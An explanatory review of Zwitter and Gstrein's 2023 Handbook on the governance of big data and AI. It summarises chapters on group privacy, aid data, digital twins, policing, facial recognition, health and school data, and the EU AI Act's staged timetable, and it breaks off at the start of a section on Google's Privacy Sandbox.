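# Zwitter and Gstrein's Handbook on the Politics and Governance of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence

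## What is the Handbook, and how was it received?

The *Handbook on the Politics and Governance of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* is an academic collection of sixteen chapters on how societies steer the use of data and AI, and how they might do it better. Andrej Zwitter and Oskar J. Gstrein of the University of Groningen in the Netherlands edited it. The British academic publisher Edward Elgar published it in June 2023 in its series Elgar Handbooks in Political Science. Like most academic handbooks, it is a thick volume of separate essays by specialists rather than a manual, with 31 contributors and a little over 500 pages.

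The electronic edition of Zwitter and Gstrein's Handbook came out on 13 June 2023, according to the record for one chapter, Gellers and Gunkel's *Artificial Intelligence and international human rights law* (2023). A bookseller's listing dates the hardback a week later, on 20 June.

### The editors and their aims

Both editors work at Campus Fryslân, Groningen's interdisciplinary faculty in Leeuwarden. Zwitter trained as a lawyer in Graz, with a doctorate on preventing terrorism through international law, and later headed Groningen's department of political sciences and founded its Data Research Centre, according to his University of Groningen staff page, *A.J. (Andrej Janko) Zwitter, Prof*. He also edited the *Journal of Humanitarian Action* for some years, which may explain the book's chapter on aid agencies. Gstrein has a background in law and philosophy and came to Groningen to work with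 the first UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy. He studies how general principles, such as human rights, become specific rules. When the book appeared, he was an assistant professor and ran the bachelor's programme in data science and society. The university now lists him as professor of data governance and digital autonomy, and Zwitter as professor of political theory and governance.

The publisher describes the Handbook as an "accessible overview" of current debates in politics, law and governance, for students, researchers and policymakers. The publisher also says it uses data science to investigate how technology, society and governance affect each other. This second claim is harder to believe because, going by the titles, most chapters are law, political theory or policy analysis, and only the two on computer models of real systems come close to data science. The editors also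 described their concerns in a podcast interview, *The Politics and Governance of Big Data and AI* (2024). Its notes list the pressure that data and algorithms put on governance, privacy and human agency, and end with the question of what it means to stay human in the age of AI.

The table of contents gives no author for the foreword, but Paul Nemitz probably wrote it, since he is the only listed contributor without a chapter or a share in the introduction. He would be an apt choice. A podcast from the company MOSTLY AI introduced him as the European Commission's principal adviser on justice policy, who had led the reform that produced the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and was by then closely involved in the AI Act.

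### Big data, datafication and governance

Big data means data sets so large, varied or fast-growing that people analyse them by automated methods, often for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Police crime maps are an example. Zwitter explained in an interview with E-International Relations, a website on world politics, that these maps become rather unreliable over a long period. The software uses records of past crimes to forecast where and on which days new ones are likely, and the police send patrols there. Fewer crimes then enter the records for those places, so the next forecast relies on data that the last one helped to change. Zwitter treats big data and AI together because machine learning is the usual way to extract information from the data.

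Datafication, the step before that, turns an activity such as schooling into data that a computer can store and analyse. A teacher who watches a child struggle with fractions learns something about the child, but a learning app records each wrong answer and the seconds spent on it. The school or the app's maker can use that record years later for purposes nobody had in mind during the lesson.

Governance covers all the ways of steering conduct, including law, technical standards, company rules and design choices. This definition is wide enough that a chapter on the engineering of web browsers can appear beside one on human rights treaties. But it also makes almost anything count as governance, so a reader has to keep asking who is steering whom, and with what power to enforce it. On enforcement, Zwitter complained in the same interview that companies' own principles and codes of conduct are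 few and often lack the force of law, and he wanted regulation to close the gap. He also argued that digital harms often add up from many people's small actions, which makes it hard to blame any one person and calls for collective measures. The handbook's contributors may not share these views.

### Five parts, sixteen chapters

Part I contains only the editors' introduction. Part II, "Conceptual perspectives", begins with Linnet Taylor on group privacy and abnormal justice. Group privacy is the idea that a group formed by data analysis has a privacy interest beyond those of its individual members. Abnormal justice is the philosopher Nancy Fraser's term for disputes in which the parties disagree about what justice concerns, who counts and how to decide. Susanne Schmuck and the two editors follow with a chapter on big data in humanitarian work. The other two chapters cover digital twins, which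 are close computer models of real systems, updated with data from those systems. Dirk Helbing and Javier Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo discuss the potential and limits of digital twins, and Eko Rahmadian, Daniel Feitosa and Zwitter discuss a case from tourism.

The title of Part III, "Principle-based approaches to the governance of big data and AI", fits its chapters poorly. It suits Elizabeth Coombs and Halefom Abraha, who build on international human rights law, the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect and protect human rights. It may also suit Christopher Lamont and Medlir Mema's chapter on digital tools in transitional justice, which is the reckoning of a society with past mass abuses. But Amelia Hadfield and Alex Leveringhaus write on autonomous weapons and international relations theory, and Malcolm Campbell-Verduyn writes on technology and power in international political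 economy. Both fields try to explain how states and markets behave rather than set out principles for governance.

Part IV, which contains the sectoral chapters, is the longest part, at about 184 pages according to the page ranges listed in the index EconPapers. Andrew Wootton, Caroline Davey and colleagues write about the design of security technology, and Lukasz Olejnik writes about Privacy Sandbox, Google's project for web advertising with less tracking. Catherine Jasserand's chapter on facial recognition in public spaces is the longest in the book, at 43 pages. Nikolaus Forgó and colleagues cover health data, and Theresa Henne and Gstrein cover the "datafied" school.

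Part V, "Autonomous systems, rights and duties", is the shortest of the main parts. Joshua Gellers and David Gunkel ask what AI means for human rights law, and Nynke Vellinga asks what autonomous systems mean for the law on liability for damage. Taís Fernanda Blauth ends the book with autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. She asks whether meaningful human control is enough, the principle that people must understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to be accountable for it.

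Weapons and human rights law each appear in two different parts, and the humanitarian chapter is grouped with the concepts although its title names a sector. Anyone looking for a single subject will find it more easily through the chapter list than through the parts.

Some of the book is free to read. The publisher's page mentions "one or more Open Access chapters" and the notes to the editors' interview call the book partially open access, but neither names the chapters.

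The chapter titles have two gaps that stand out more now than they would have in 2023. None of the sixteen mentions general-purpose AI, meaning models like the ones behind ChatGPT that a company trains once and people then use for many purposes. Nor does any mention computing power, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train such models. Some chapters may still touch on either subject in passing. The editors seem to have noticed the first gap, because a year later they wrote about general-purpose AI with a Groningen colleague. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, argued that the EU's approach to these models marks a shift from reacting to technology towards acting ahead of it. They left open whether the law was enforceable, democratically legitimate and fit to last.

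### A book from before the AI Act

The Handbook came out about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A volume with this many authors takes a long time to edit and print, so most of it was probably written before that release. The library record for Zwitter and Gstrein, which repeats the editors' posts as the book gives them, still calls Zwitter dean of the faculty. He had left that post by February 2023, and the university had announced his departure in November 2022 in *UG/Campus Fryslân dean Andrej Zwitter back to research and education* (2022). Perhaps nobody updated the line, but it suggests that the text was settled in 2022.

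The Handbook's publication date matters most for the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI, which sets duties according to the risk of a use. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and the final text appeared in July 2024, so any chapter in the Handbook that discusses it is describing a draft. That draft changed a good deal during the negotiations, when the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* presents this as proof that the lawmakers could adapt. That seems fair for the text of the Act, though the article concedes that enforcement is the real test.

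*AI Act*, the European Commission's public guide to the law, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and, with narrow exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. High-risk uses, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications and AI in robot-assisted surgery, are legal under strict conditions. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements, and minimal-risk systems are unregulated. General-purpose models have separate rules, which depend on what a model can do rather than on a particular use.

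These rules are taking effect in stages, and some are behind schedule. The timetable below follows the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; governance bodies; penalties, except fines on providers of those models |
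| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban; a transparency duty for certain content-generating systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state should have a regulatory sandbox (a supervised setting for trying out AI systems) in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in listed areas such as education and employment |
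| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, days before the old deadline for the first group. It also eased requirements for some types of business and added the ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

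The main reason for the delay is that the EU's harmonised technical standards were not ready. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

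Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Omnibus was a wasted chance. She regards the Act as overregulation, with excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only gave the EU more time. She has a point about the high-risk rules, since sixteen more months (she counts seventeen) don't reduce the duties themselves, but the new ban is more than cosmetic. Gstrein also disliked the Omnibus when it was still a proposal, but apparently for a very different reason. In the subtitle of his essay *The EU AI Act*, he criticizes a "lack of vision" that threatens constitutional AI governance, so he doesn't seem to be arguing for lighter rules.

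### Reception

The easiest praise to find for the Handbook is in endorsements printed by its publisher. Evelyn Ruppert of Goldsmiths, University of London, calls it "a solid introduction to key debates", and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology commends its "insightful analyses". Publishers ask for such endorsements and print the favorable ones. Van den Hoven is also not an outsider, since he wrote a 2021 article on algorithms and medical triage with Zwitter, Helbing and several others, which is on the reading list for the editors' podcast interview. Such connections are not improper, and academic fields are small.

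Searches for the Handbook by title found no independent review, only library catalogues, bookshops and short notices. One such notice, in *Complexity Digest* on 9 June 2023, repeats the publisher's description of the book and adds no opinion. This is weak evidence that no review exists, because such searches could easily miss one in a specialist journal. EconPapers leaves the book's citation field blank, which is not the same as a count of zero. It is also unclear how often other scholars cite the individual chapters, or whether anyone teaches from them.

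The editors present their own book in the March 2024 podcast interview, so the interview cannot count as reception either. The Regulatory Review's *Responsible Enforcement Will Be Critical to AI Act's Impact* summarised their later article on general-purpose AI (2024) for a wider audience, but it was not about the Handbook.

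## How do its chapters link data and AI to justice, aid and planning?

In the Handbook's first chapter after the introduction, Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University doubts that the promise many companies make to use data and AI responsibly can settle disputes about who gains and who loses from the technology. The next four chapters cover aid agencies, digital twins and the aftermath of mass abuse. The same dispute recurs in them because one party holds the data and another is affected by how it is used.

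### Two meanings of responsibility

Taylor (2023), in the abstract of *Can AI governance be progressive?*, distinguishes two senses of "responsibility". The first is an ideal, a set of goals and practices under which developers answer for damage, work openly and try to do good. The second is a construct that has political effects. A company that announces a responsible AI programme also presents itself as the judge of its own conduct and sets the terms of that judgement. Taylor concentrates on the second sense and suggests that it operates independently of the first. If so, a firm could sincerely believe in its principles and still use them to keep control of the decisions.

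According to the abstract of the chapter's preprint, *Can AI governance be progressive?* (2022), big data became a policy tool while people still held older assumptions about privacy and data reuse. Those assumptions failed in the 2010s, when institutions began to use big data to intervene in people's lives on a mass scale. Companies and public bodies responded with guidelines and talk of "responsible data". In Taylor's view, these break down as soon as people disagree about who is included or about later structural effects, such as those on sustainability.

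Taylor had already studied company guidelines with Lina Dencik, then at Cardiff University. In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) argue that the guidelines' main weakness is that they address the individual employee. An analyst can follow every rule on consent and confidentiality while the employer, as part of its business model, uses the work in a way that violates people's rights. Staff at Cambridge Analytica and Global Science Research, the two firms that made Facebook users' data available for targeting US voters in 2016, claimed to have done their own parts properly. The guidelines' wording is also a problem, because "be fair" means different things to different people, while a precise list of harms may suggest that anything unlisted is allowed.

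Taylor and Dencik were also suspicious of the timing, because firms tended to produce ethics guidelines when their reputations were suffering and regulation was a real possibility. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, told the European Parliament that industry members had refused to allow the words "red lines" in the group's document.

Some of this evidence about motives comes from campaigners and from Metzinger, who argued the other side. A manager at the data analytics company Palantir told Taylor and Dencik that its ethics work was a "real credible effort". But the point about individual employees holds even if every firm is sincere.

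### Group privacy and abnormal justice

Company ethics codes also tend to treat data as harmless once nobody can trace them to a person. For example, a mobile phone company might give an aid agency its location records with the names removed, and the agency might use them to map the routes that refugees take towards a border. Location data are hard to anonymise, but even if nobody can be identified, a border force that obtains the map can close the route. That would harm everyone travelling on it, including people who never owned a phone. It would violate the group's privacy even though no individual's privacy had suffered in the usual sense. The people on the map may not know that an analyst has grouped them, which makes it hard for them to complain together.

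Existing law sometimes applies to such cases, but late. Taylor and Dencik describe an AI system on a production line that measured the average speed at which workers did a task, and those below the average lost their jobs. The view at a 2018 data protection conference was that the data became personal, and so came under EU data protection law, when they affected the workers, who by then were already losing their jobs. The law may be changing, however. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, observe that privacy law and the new law on AI are starting to give affected groups a part in governance.

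Taylor takes her alternative to "responsibility" from Nancy Fraser. In *Abnormal Justice*, Fraser calls justice "normal" when the parties disagree about a claim but agree on what sort of claim it is, who may make it and who should decide it. Her example of abnormal justice is about trade. Unions in rich countries try to block imports made under poor labour and environmental standards, and call this justice for workers everywhere. Workers' organisations in poorer countries call it protectionism. The two sides disagree about the standards, and also about whether the dispute is over economic distribution or democratic self-rule, whose workers matter, and whether a trade tribunal should decide.

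The refugee map has the same three problems. The aid agency may think the issue is how to distribute food and tents, while the refugees may think it is whether they are recognised as people with a say. It's also unclear who counts, since the phone company owes duties to its subscribers, the host government owes them to its citizens, and perhaps nobody owes any to the people without phones. The parties will also disagree about how to decide, with one going to a national data authority, another to the United Nations and a third to the company's ethics board. An analyst can follow a guideline to be fair only if somebody has already answered these questions.

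According to the preprint's abstract, Fraser's approach is more useful because it requires understanding how affected groups define their own interests. Taylor combines it with the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's "agonistic pluralism", roughly the view that democratic opponents should treat each other as legitimate and not expect their conflict to end in consensus.

Fraser herself states a difficulty here. When the basic terms of justice are open, people can challenge wrongs that the old terms hid, but they cannot put those wrongs right without a fairly stable framework for judging claims and institutions able to provide a remedy. Agonism gives the refugees an argument, but they still need a tribunal to rule on it.

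### Can governing data still govern AI?

*Governing data and artificial intelligence for all*, a study Taylor wrote with three colleagues for the European Parliament (Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues, 2022), partly fills this gap by proposing four benchmarks. Good governance of data should strengthen public infrastructure and public goods, include the people affected, let them contest decisions and hold someone to account, and take responsibility for effects elsewhere in the world.

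The benchmarks matter because the popular tools can serve almost any purpose. In a data trust, for example, trustees manage data on other people's behalf, but the study found that big technology companies in other regions had used the idea to gain control over data of public value. The study also proposed sharing oversight among municipalities, associations and interest groups, because the damage is often small for each person and becomes visible only after enough people have complained. Zwitter makes a similar point about digital harms that add up.

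According to its abstract, *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (Taylor, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) applies the same benchmarks to a range of approaches, including treating data as a market good or a strategic national asset, and alternatives such as data cooperatives and Indigenous control of data. The title's claim is plausible, since AI systems learn from data, but they also need computing power, which a community that controls its own data may still have to rent. The 2022 study warned that AI would continue to rely on large commercial computing infrastructure unless governments paid for public alternatives.

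Dencik (2025), in *What role can governance play in data justice?*, calls the benchmarks ambitious and considered, but argues in the paper's abstract that powerful interests promoting unfettered AI have pushed governance itself to the margins. Dencik concludes that benchmarks will be meaningful only if they take account of that politics and connect with political mobilisation. The objection is harder to dismiss because Dencik is Taylor's former co-author, not an opponent of regulation.

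A second commentary, *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance* (Hintz, 2025), describes one form that mobilisation could take. It reports on research into British citizen juries and similar bodies, in which a small group of people deliberates on a public question. People without expertise could discuss data and AI in enough depth to make recommendations, a few of which directly affected policy. But the juries rarely had any power to decide, and the organisers could steer them, for example towards accepting a use of data. Hintz therefore also wants community activism and civil society campaigns.

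Taylor, de Souza and colleagues (2025) reply in *Governing AI (also) means governing markets, institutions and people*. Its summary covers whether the "AI wars" have made data governance obsolete, and the arguments for contesting the capture of data governance and its present limits. It gives no verdict, but the added "also" in the title looks like a partial concession.

Dencik seems to be right about the order of events. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which fits her account, although the main reason was that technical standards were late. The benchmarks can still help a campaign decide what to ask for, though they can't create one.

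### Aid agencies and other people's data

Aid agencies also face this imbalance. They have used big data for years and have written guidelines and handbooks on the risks, but private companies own much of the data. Schmuck, Zwitter and Gstrein (2023) argue in the abstract of *Big Data and the humanitarian sector* that dependence on these companies gives them power over agencies and endangers the humanitarian principles, usually listed as humanity, impartiality, neutrality and independence.

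An agency that plans its deliveries from phone records will most easily find people who have phones, so its aid may be less impartial. If the phone operator also works for a government at war, the agency's neutrality is in doubt. The agency also depends on the operator, which can stop sharing data at any time. Schmuck and colleagues warn that "data philanthropy", in which companies donate data, can become ethical whitewashing, while the companies come to see human suffering as a form of demand.

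In their abstract, they call for a better understanding of the humanitarian principles now that companies have entered the field. That seems a weak response to the problem they describe. If Taylor is right that principles do little against an imbalance of power, understanding them better won't change who owns the phone records. A contract that obliges an operator to share data in an emergency, or a public source of the same data, might do more.

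### What makes a system hard to copy?

An agency's map shows one aspect of a population, while a digital twin would copy the whole system and perhaps act on the original. Dirk Helbing and Javier Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo, computational social scientists at ETH Zurich, examine how far such copying can go, from easy cases to ones they consider impossible. An author's version of their chapter, Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo (2022), *Digital Twins*, is free to read.

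Buildings, roads and landscapes are easy to capture in data because they hardly change and engineers can measure them. Taking more measurements gives a more accurate average unless the instruments are biased. The data usually leave out how people use these places, which designers often fail to foresee.

A factory adds processes that unfold over time. Its goal is normally clear (profit), so optimisation works reasonably well. But for some planning problems, the time to compute the best answer grows so fast that managers must calculate in advance or accept a simplification. Delays between a change in demand and the response can make production unstable. Machines also break down, and some costs fall on outsiders the model leaves out.

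Weather, climate and ecosystems are even harder to copy. A close copy might need millions or billions of sensors, all slightly inexact. Small errors can grow, and a system can suddenly tip into a different state. The system may also change faster than a learning algorithm can learn it.

On a busy road, the same conditions can lead to free flow or a jam, depending on small fluctuations in density, so a digital twin with the right number of cars can still mispredict a jam. Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo point out that certain cruise control systems, which react only to the distance and speed of the car ahead, can dissolve jams without a central controller. They add that financial markets work better when traders decide in different ways, so a twin that gave every trader the same rule would misrepresent the market.

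Individuals learn, change their goals and give words new meanings. A modeller has to infer their intentions from their actions, and can be mistaken or deceived. Some things that people care about, such as dignity and trust, may never be quantifiable.

Societies combine all of these difficulties with another: people form groups, which change how their members behave. Atoms, according to the chapter, stay much the same when they join into molecules. Chemists might dispute that contrast, but the point about people doesn't depend on it.

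### Does complexity outgrow data?

Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo also claim that, as more things connect, complexity grows faster than the volume of data. They describe this growth as factorial, which is faster than exponential. For comparison, *n* components have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups and *n*! possible orderings.

| Components | Pairs | Non-empty groups | Orderings |
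|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 31 | 120 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 | about 2.4 quintillion |

Only the number of orderings grows factorially, so the claim is strictly true only where sequence matters, as it may when one power line fails before another. The table also counts possible interactions, most of which never matter. Two traffic lights at opposite ends of a city seldom affect each other, so a modeller can usually leave that pair out. The argument leaves room for a useful twin of a city, but it shows that any such twin omits nearly all the possible interactions and that its builders can't be certain beforehand which omissions will cause problems.

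### Why not optimise everything?

Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo would object to running a society with even a perfect digital twin, because the operator would have to choose a goal function, a formula that turns everything that matters into one number to maximise. There is no scientific way to decide whether that number should be income per head, health, life expectancy or sustainability.

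Their example is a journey with two routes, one of 102 minutes and one of 103. A system that minimises travel time picks the first, which saves less than one per cent of the time. But the second may be prettier, or pass a shop and save a trip later in the week. They want software to show several good options and how they differ, and let the traveller choose.

Adding scenery and shopping to the optimisation formula would still leave somebody to decide how many minutes a view is worth, and the answer differs between people and between days. The harder objection is that many public decisions can't be offered as a menu of individual choices, because a city can't build a tram line for some residents and not for others. The authors accept that politics has to balance such goals, but they say less about who chooses the options on the screen, which is a considerable power.

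Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo have a stronger argument against replacing politics with digital twins. They fear that a system that collected everyone's preferences in place of voting would impose the majority's will on minorities, and that officials would believe a person's twin over the person when the two disagreed.

Some of the chapter is conjecture, though its case against a single goal function does not depend on those parts. The authors discuss Sentient World, a simulation project that the US Department of Defense and several large companies promoted. They think it not "far-fetched" that someone has since built a twin of the whole world from surveillance data, but offer no direct evidence that it exists. They also call surveillance by nanoparticles inside the body conceivable, without documenting any case of it. They say that a finance system which measures the side effects of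 people's decisions and prices them in several new currencies is probably the best known path to sustainability. They do not compare it in detail with any alternative, and their reference for it is a book that Helbing co-edited.

### A test from hurricane forecasting

Weather is a fair test of the limits on prediction described in the chapter, which uses it as an example of chaos, because AI has since changed how forecasters work. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), reported that through 6 September of the 2026 season the DeepMind model also predicted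 storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

This is a large gain, but chaos still limits the forecast. In the simplest picture, a small error doubles every so many days until the forecast is useless. Each halving of the initial error therefore extends the useful range by only one doubling period. Forecasters can keep making such gains without ever being able to forecast next year's storms.

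The forecasts do count against another part of the chapter. Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo were sceptical of approaches that rely on data without enough domain knowledge, and noted that simpler models often predict better. For hurricanes, a model that learned from data has predicted paths better than the center's own experts, who could already consult AI models. But it had advantages that a twin of society would lack. Meteorologists have decades of consistent records, and forecasts don't change a hurricane's course, while they can change how people behave.

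### Records for planners and for courts

If every digital twin must simplify, the people who live with it need to know which simplifications its builders chose. In chapter 4, Eko Rahmadian, Daniel Feitosa and Zwitter address this problem by applying a framework for documenting design decisions to a digital twin for tourism. Such a record typically sets out the problem, the options, the choice and the reasons for it. For example, a team might record that it counted visitors by their phone signals because cameras cost more. An official could then learn, years later, why the figures omit day trippers without local phone service. The method suits the modest twins that Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo approve of. Residents can use the record to contest specific design decisions, but it gives them no right to have those decisions changed.

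In chapter 5, Christopher Lamont and Medlir Mema discuss transitional justice, which usually means criminal trials, truth commissions, reparations for victims, and reform of the police and army after a war or dictatorship. Digital evidence changes who can contribute, because a bystander with a phone can record a crime long before any investigator arrives. Satellite images can also show a burned village that the army has closed off. But videos can be false or lack a date and place, and a platform may delete them before a court asks for them. Investigators may also have far more footage than they can watch.

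That last problem makes software attractive for sorting the material, but opaque software is especially risky here. If nobody can explain how an algorithm chose the videos that investigators see, a defendant can't properly challenge the selection and a victim can't find out why a relative's death is missing from it. A truth commission also needs former enemies to accept its account of the past. They may already disagree about who counts as a victim and which court has the right to judge, as in Fraser's abnormal justice, and a ranking that no one can explain gives each side another reason to reject that account.

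## What rules do its chapters propose for particular uses of data and AI?

Chapters 9 to 13 and chapter 15 cover narrower subjects than a digital twin of a society, so readers can more easily check what each proposal would change and what has happened to it since. Lukasz Olejnik's chapter is about a Google project that has since mostly disappeared.

### Police software

The police crime maps that Zwitter found unreliable over long periods come from predictive policing software. PredPol, an American product, drew red boxes 150 metres square on a map for officers to patrol when they had no calls to answer. Kent Police in England paid £100,000 a year for it and ended the contract in March 2018, after five years. PredPol had a good record of predicting where crime would happen, but there was no evidence that the police were using the predictions to reduce crime, according to Wootton, Davey and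 colleagues (2023), in *Better technological security solutions through human-centred design and development*.

They regard such software as a technology developed without a clear problem to solve. They propose human-centred design, which starts from what the people involved do, need and find difficult, and then tests prototypes with them. They tried it with the state criminal police office of Lower Saxony in Germany, where a new prediction system was not changing police work as planned. In a summary of the chapter, Wootton (2023) reports that the work made information clearer and easier to pass between officers and shifts. That is useful, but the authors are judging a method they promote, and better handovers do not necessarily reduce crime, which was the test Kent's software failed.

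In principle the method puts everyone affected at the centre, but this project concentrated on police forces and their partner organisations. Someone living inside a red box might have described a different problem. The AI Act offers that person little help, because its ban on predictive software does not cover forecasts about places. It covers only software that relies solely on a profile or personality traits to predict whether an individual will offend.

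Police have become more interested in facial recognition, which turns a face on camera into a template, a mathematical description of its features, and compares it with stored templates. By 2020, at least 15 European countries had used or tried the technology in public spaces, without much public debate, according to a survey by the digital rights network EDRi cited in Jasserand's *Experiments with facial recognition technologies in public spaces* (2023). Jasserand draws on trials in France and the United Kingdom to assess whether data protection law is enough to regulate such experiments, and finds gaps.

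The main EU law here is the Law Enforcement Directive, the police counterpart of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Jasserand's (2025) lecture slides, *The EU regulation on the use of biometrics in law enforcement*, set out its test for processing sensitive biometric data. The processing must be strictly necessary, have appropriate safeguards and rest on one of three grounds: a law authorises it, it protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public. A photograph copied from social media becomes biometric data in this sense only when the police process it for recognition.

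A trial of facial recognition is hard to justify under this test, because the police must show that the technology works and that nothing less intrusive would do, and they usually say they are running the trial to get that evidence. Jasserand suggests several tools for a more deliberate approach, including impact assessments, regulatory sandboxes and experimental legislation, which normally means a temporary law that permits a trial on set conditions. Experimental legislation seems the best of these because a parliament has to approve the trial, and can set an end date and define beforehand what result would count as failure. Yeung and Li, in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, also see field trials as an important opportunity to collect evidence, but people walking past the camera cannot easily decline to take part.

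Jasserand wrote the chapter in 2022, according to the University of Groningen's *Dr Catherine Jasserand wins privacy award for paper on facial recognition technologies* (2024). Neither France nor Britain has followed its advice closely. French institutions failed to get an experimental law on facial recognition but obtained other algorithmic surveillance tools before the Paris Olympics, according to *Close Up*, a report on Jasserand's research project from CORDIS, the EU's research results service. British police resumed using facial recognition without a clear legal framework. Privacy International's *Toward Regulation* (2025) cites reports that London's Metropolitan Police scanned about a million faces in the first part of 2025, and adds that the force had announced permanent cameras in Croydon, which makes the practice hard to call an experiment.

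### What the AI Act allows the police to do

The AI Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The first exception covers only actual victims, so in Jasserand's example police could not use it for a child who is at risk of abduction by a relative.

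A national law must authorise each of these uses. A judge or independent authority must also approve the system in advance, except in an emergency, and the police must limit the search by time, place and person. They cannot rely on the software's output alone to make a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone.

Searching recorded footage later is legal but classed as high-risk. The police again need authorisation and a link to a particular crime, threat or missing person. These requirements are among the high-risk rules that now start only in December 2027, almost three years after the ban on live use took effect.

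Jasserand's slides include a case that tests this distinction. In March 2025 Hungary changed its law so that the police could fine people for attending a banned event, such as a Pride march, and use the country's CCTV network to identify them. If the police matched faces live, none of the three exceptions would seem to fit, since attending a march is not one of the listed serious crimes. If they waited and searched the recordings, the AI Act's ban would probably not apply, and the marchers would have to rely on data protection law and fundamental rights. The Act has no technical definition of "real-time", so how long the police would have to wait is open to argument.

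Jasserand argues that live and retrospective facial recognition both involve mass surveillance. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition use in public spaces under the microscope in EAB event*, this is because a live system processes everyone in view and a retrospective one depends on constant recording. According to CORDIS, the project found many safeguards in the draft Act but no proof that police need the technology. This is a strong objection because limiting a practice does not justify it.

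It is weaker when the police already have a suspect's picture and compare it with a database, because they don't need to scan a crowd. But the French criminal records database used for such searches held about six million images of suspects and victims in 2019, so people who had reported a crime could be in it too.

### Health records and school records

Medical AI needs large numbers of patient records, which the law treats as especially sensitive. According to its abstract, *Big Data, AI, and Health Data* (Forgó, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) examines how data protection rules affect both medical research and patients' rights. Suppose a hospital in Vienna wants to train a model on scans from three EU countries. The GDPR applies in all three, but it allows each country to add its own conditions for health data. If the hospital adds a British partner, it must also follow the UK's post-Brexit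 rules.

Forgó and colleagues pay particular attention to regulatory sandboxes, discussing those in the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act and one that Moscow introduced in July 2020 for AI, including uses of health data. A sandbox can mean close supervision of developers or mainly an exemption from rules that protect patients, depending on who supervises it and whether a patient can object.

The EU has since taken a more direct approach with the European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in March 2025. It gives patients electronic access to their records and lets doctors in other member states read them. It also sets rules for reusing the data. A researcher or company will apply to a national body for a permit, then work on the data in a secure computing environment without seeing patients' names. The regulation forbids reuse for some purposes, such as advertising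 and decisions about insurance premiums. Most of the rules on reuse apply from March 2029.

This should help the hospital in Vienna more than a sandbox would, because it creates a common procedure for getting the scans. Patients have a right to opt out of reuse, but nobody has to ask for their consent first. Opting out also doesn't protect group privacy, since a study that links a disease to one neighbourhood can harm residents who kept their records out of it.

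Opting out is harder still at school, because children have to attend and the teacher chooses the software. In *Governing the ‘datafied’ school*, Henne and Gstrein (2023) find European data protection law inadequate for schools, according to the abstract. They draw instead on informational self-determination, a constitutional right that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised in 1983 in a case about a census. According to a longer version of the abstract, this right appeals to them because it treats limits on the flow of data as necessary for a person's free development.

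That argument applies well to children. A pupil who knows that the software keeps every wrong answer may stop guessing, and guessing is part of learning. A 16-year-old may also have to live with a profile based on how they behaved at 12. A school could cause both problems while following its privacy policy perfectly, without any leak or misuse of the data.

Henne and Gstrein's proposed remedy is less definite than their diagnosis. They call for a "nuanced governance approach" that balances individual control and privacy with the needs and visions of the school community. But a community can outvote the child whose data are at stake. A firmer rule might require learning records to be deleted at the end of each school year unless the pupil's family asked to keep them, and leave the choice of software to the community. The AI Act sets one clear limit by banning emotion recognition in schools,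 except for medical or safety reasons. Its postponed rules for high-risk systems cover software that scores exams, but may not cover a learning app that only stores a child's mistakes.

### Should anyone govern Google's Privacy Sandbox?

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser to recognise a visitor later. A third-party cookie belongs to another company with content on the page. If a shoe shop and a newspaper both carry content from the same advertising firm, the browser sends that firm its cookie on both visits. The firm can then tell that the person reading about knee pain today was looking at running shoes yesterday.

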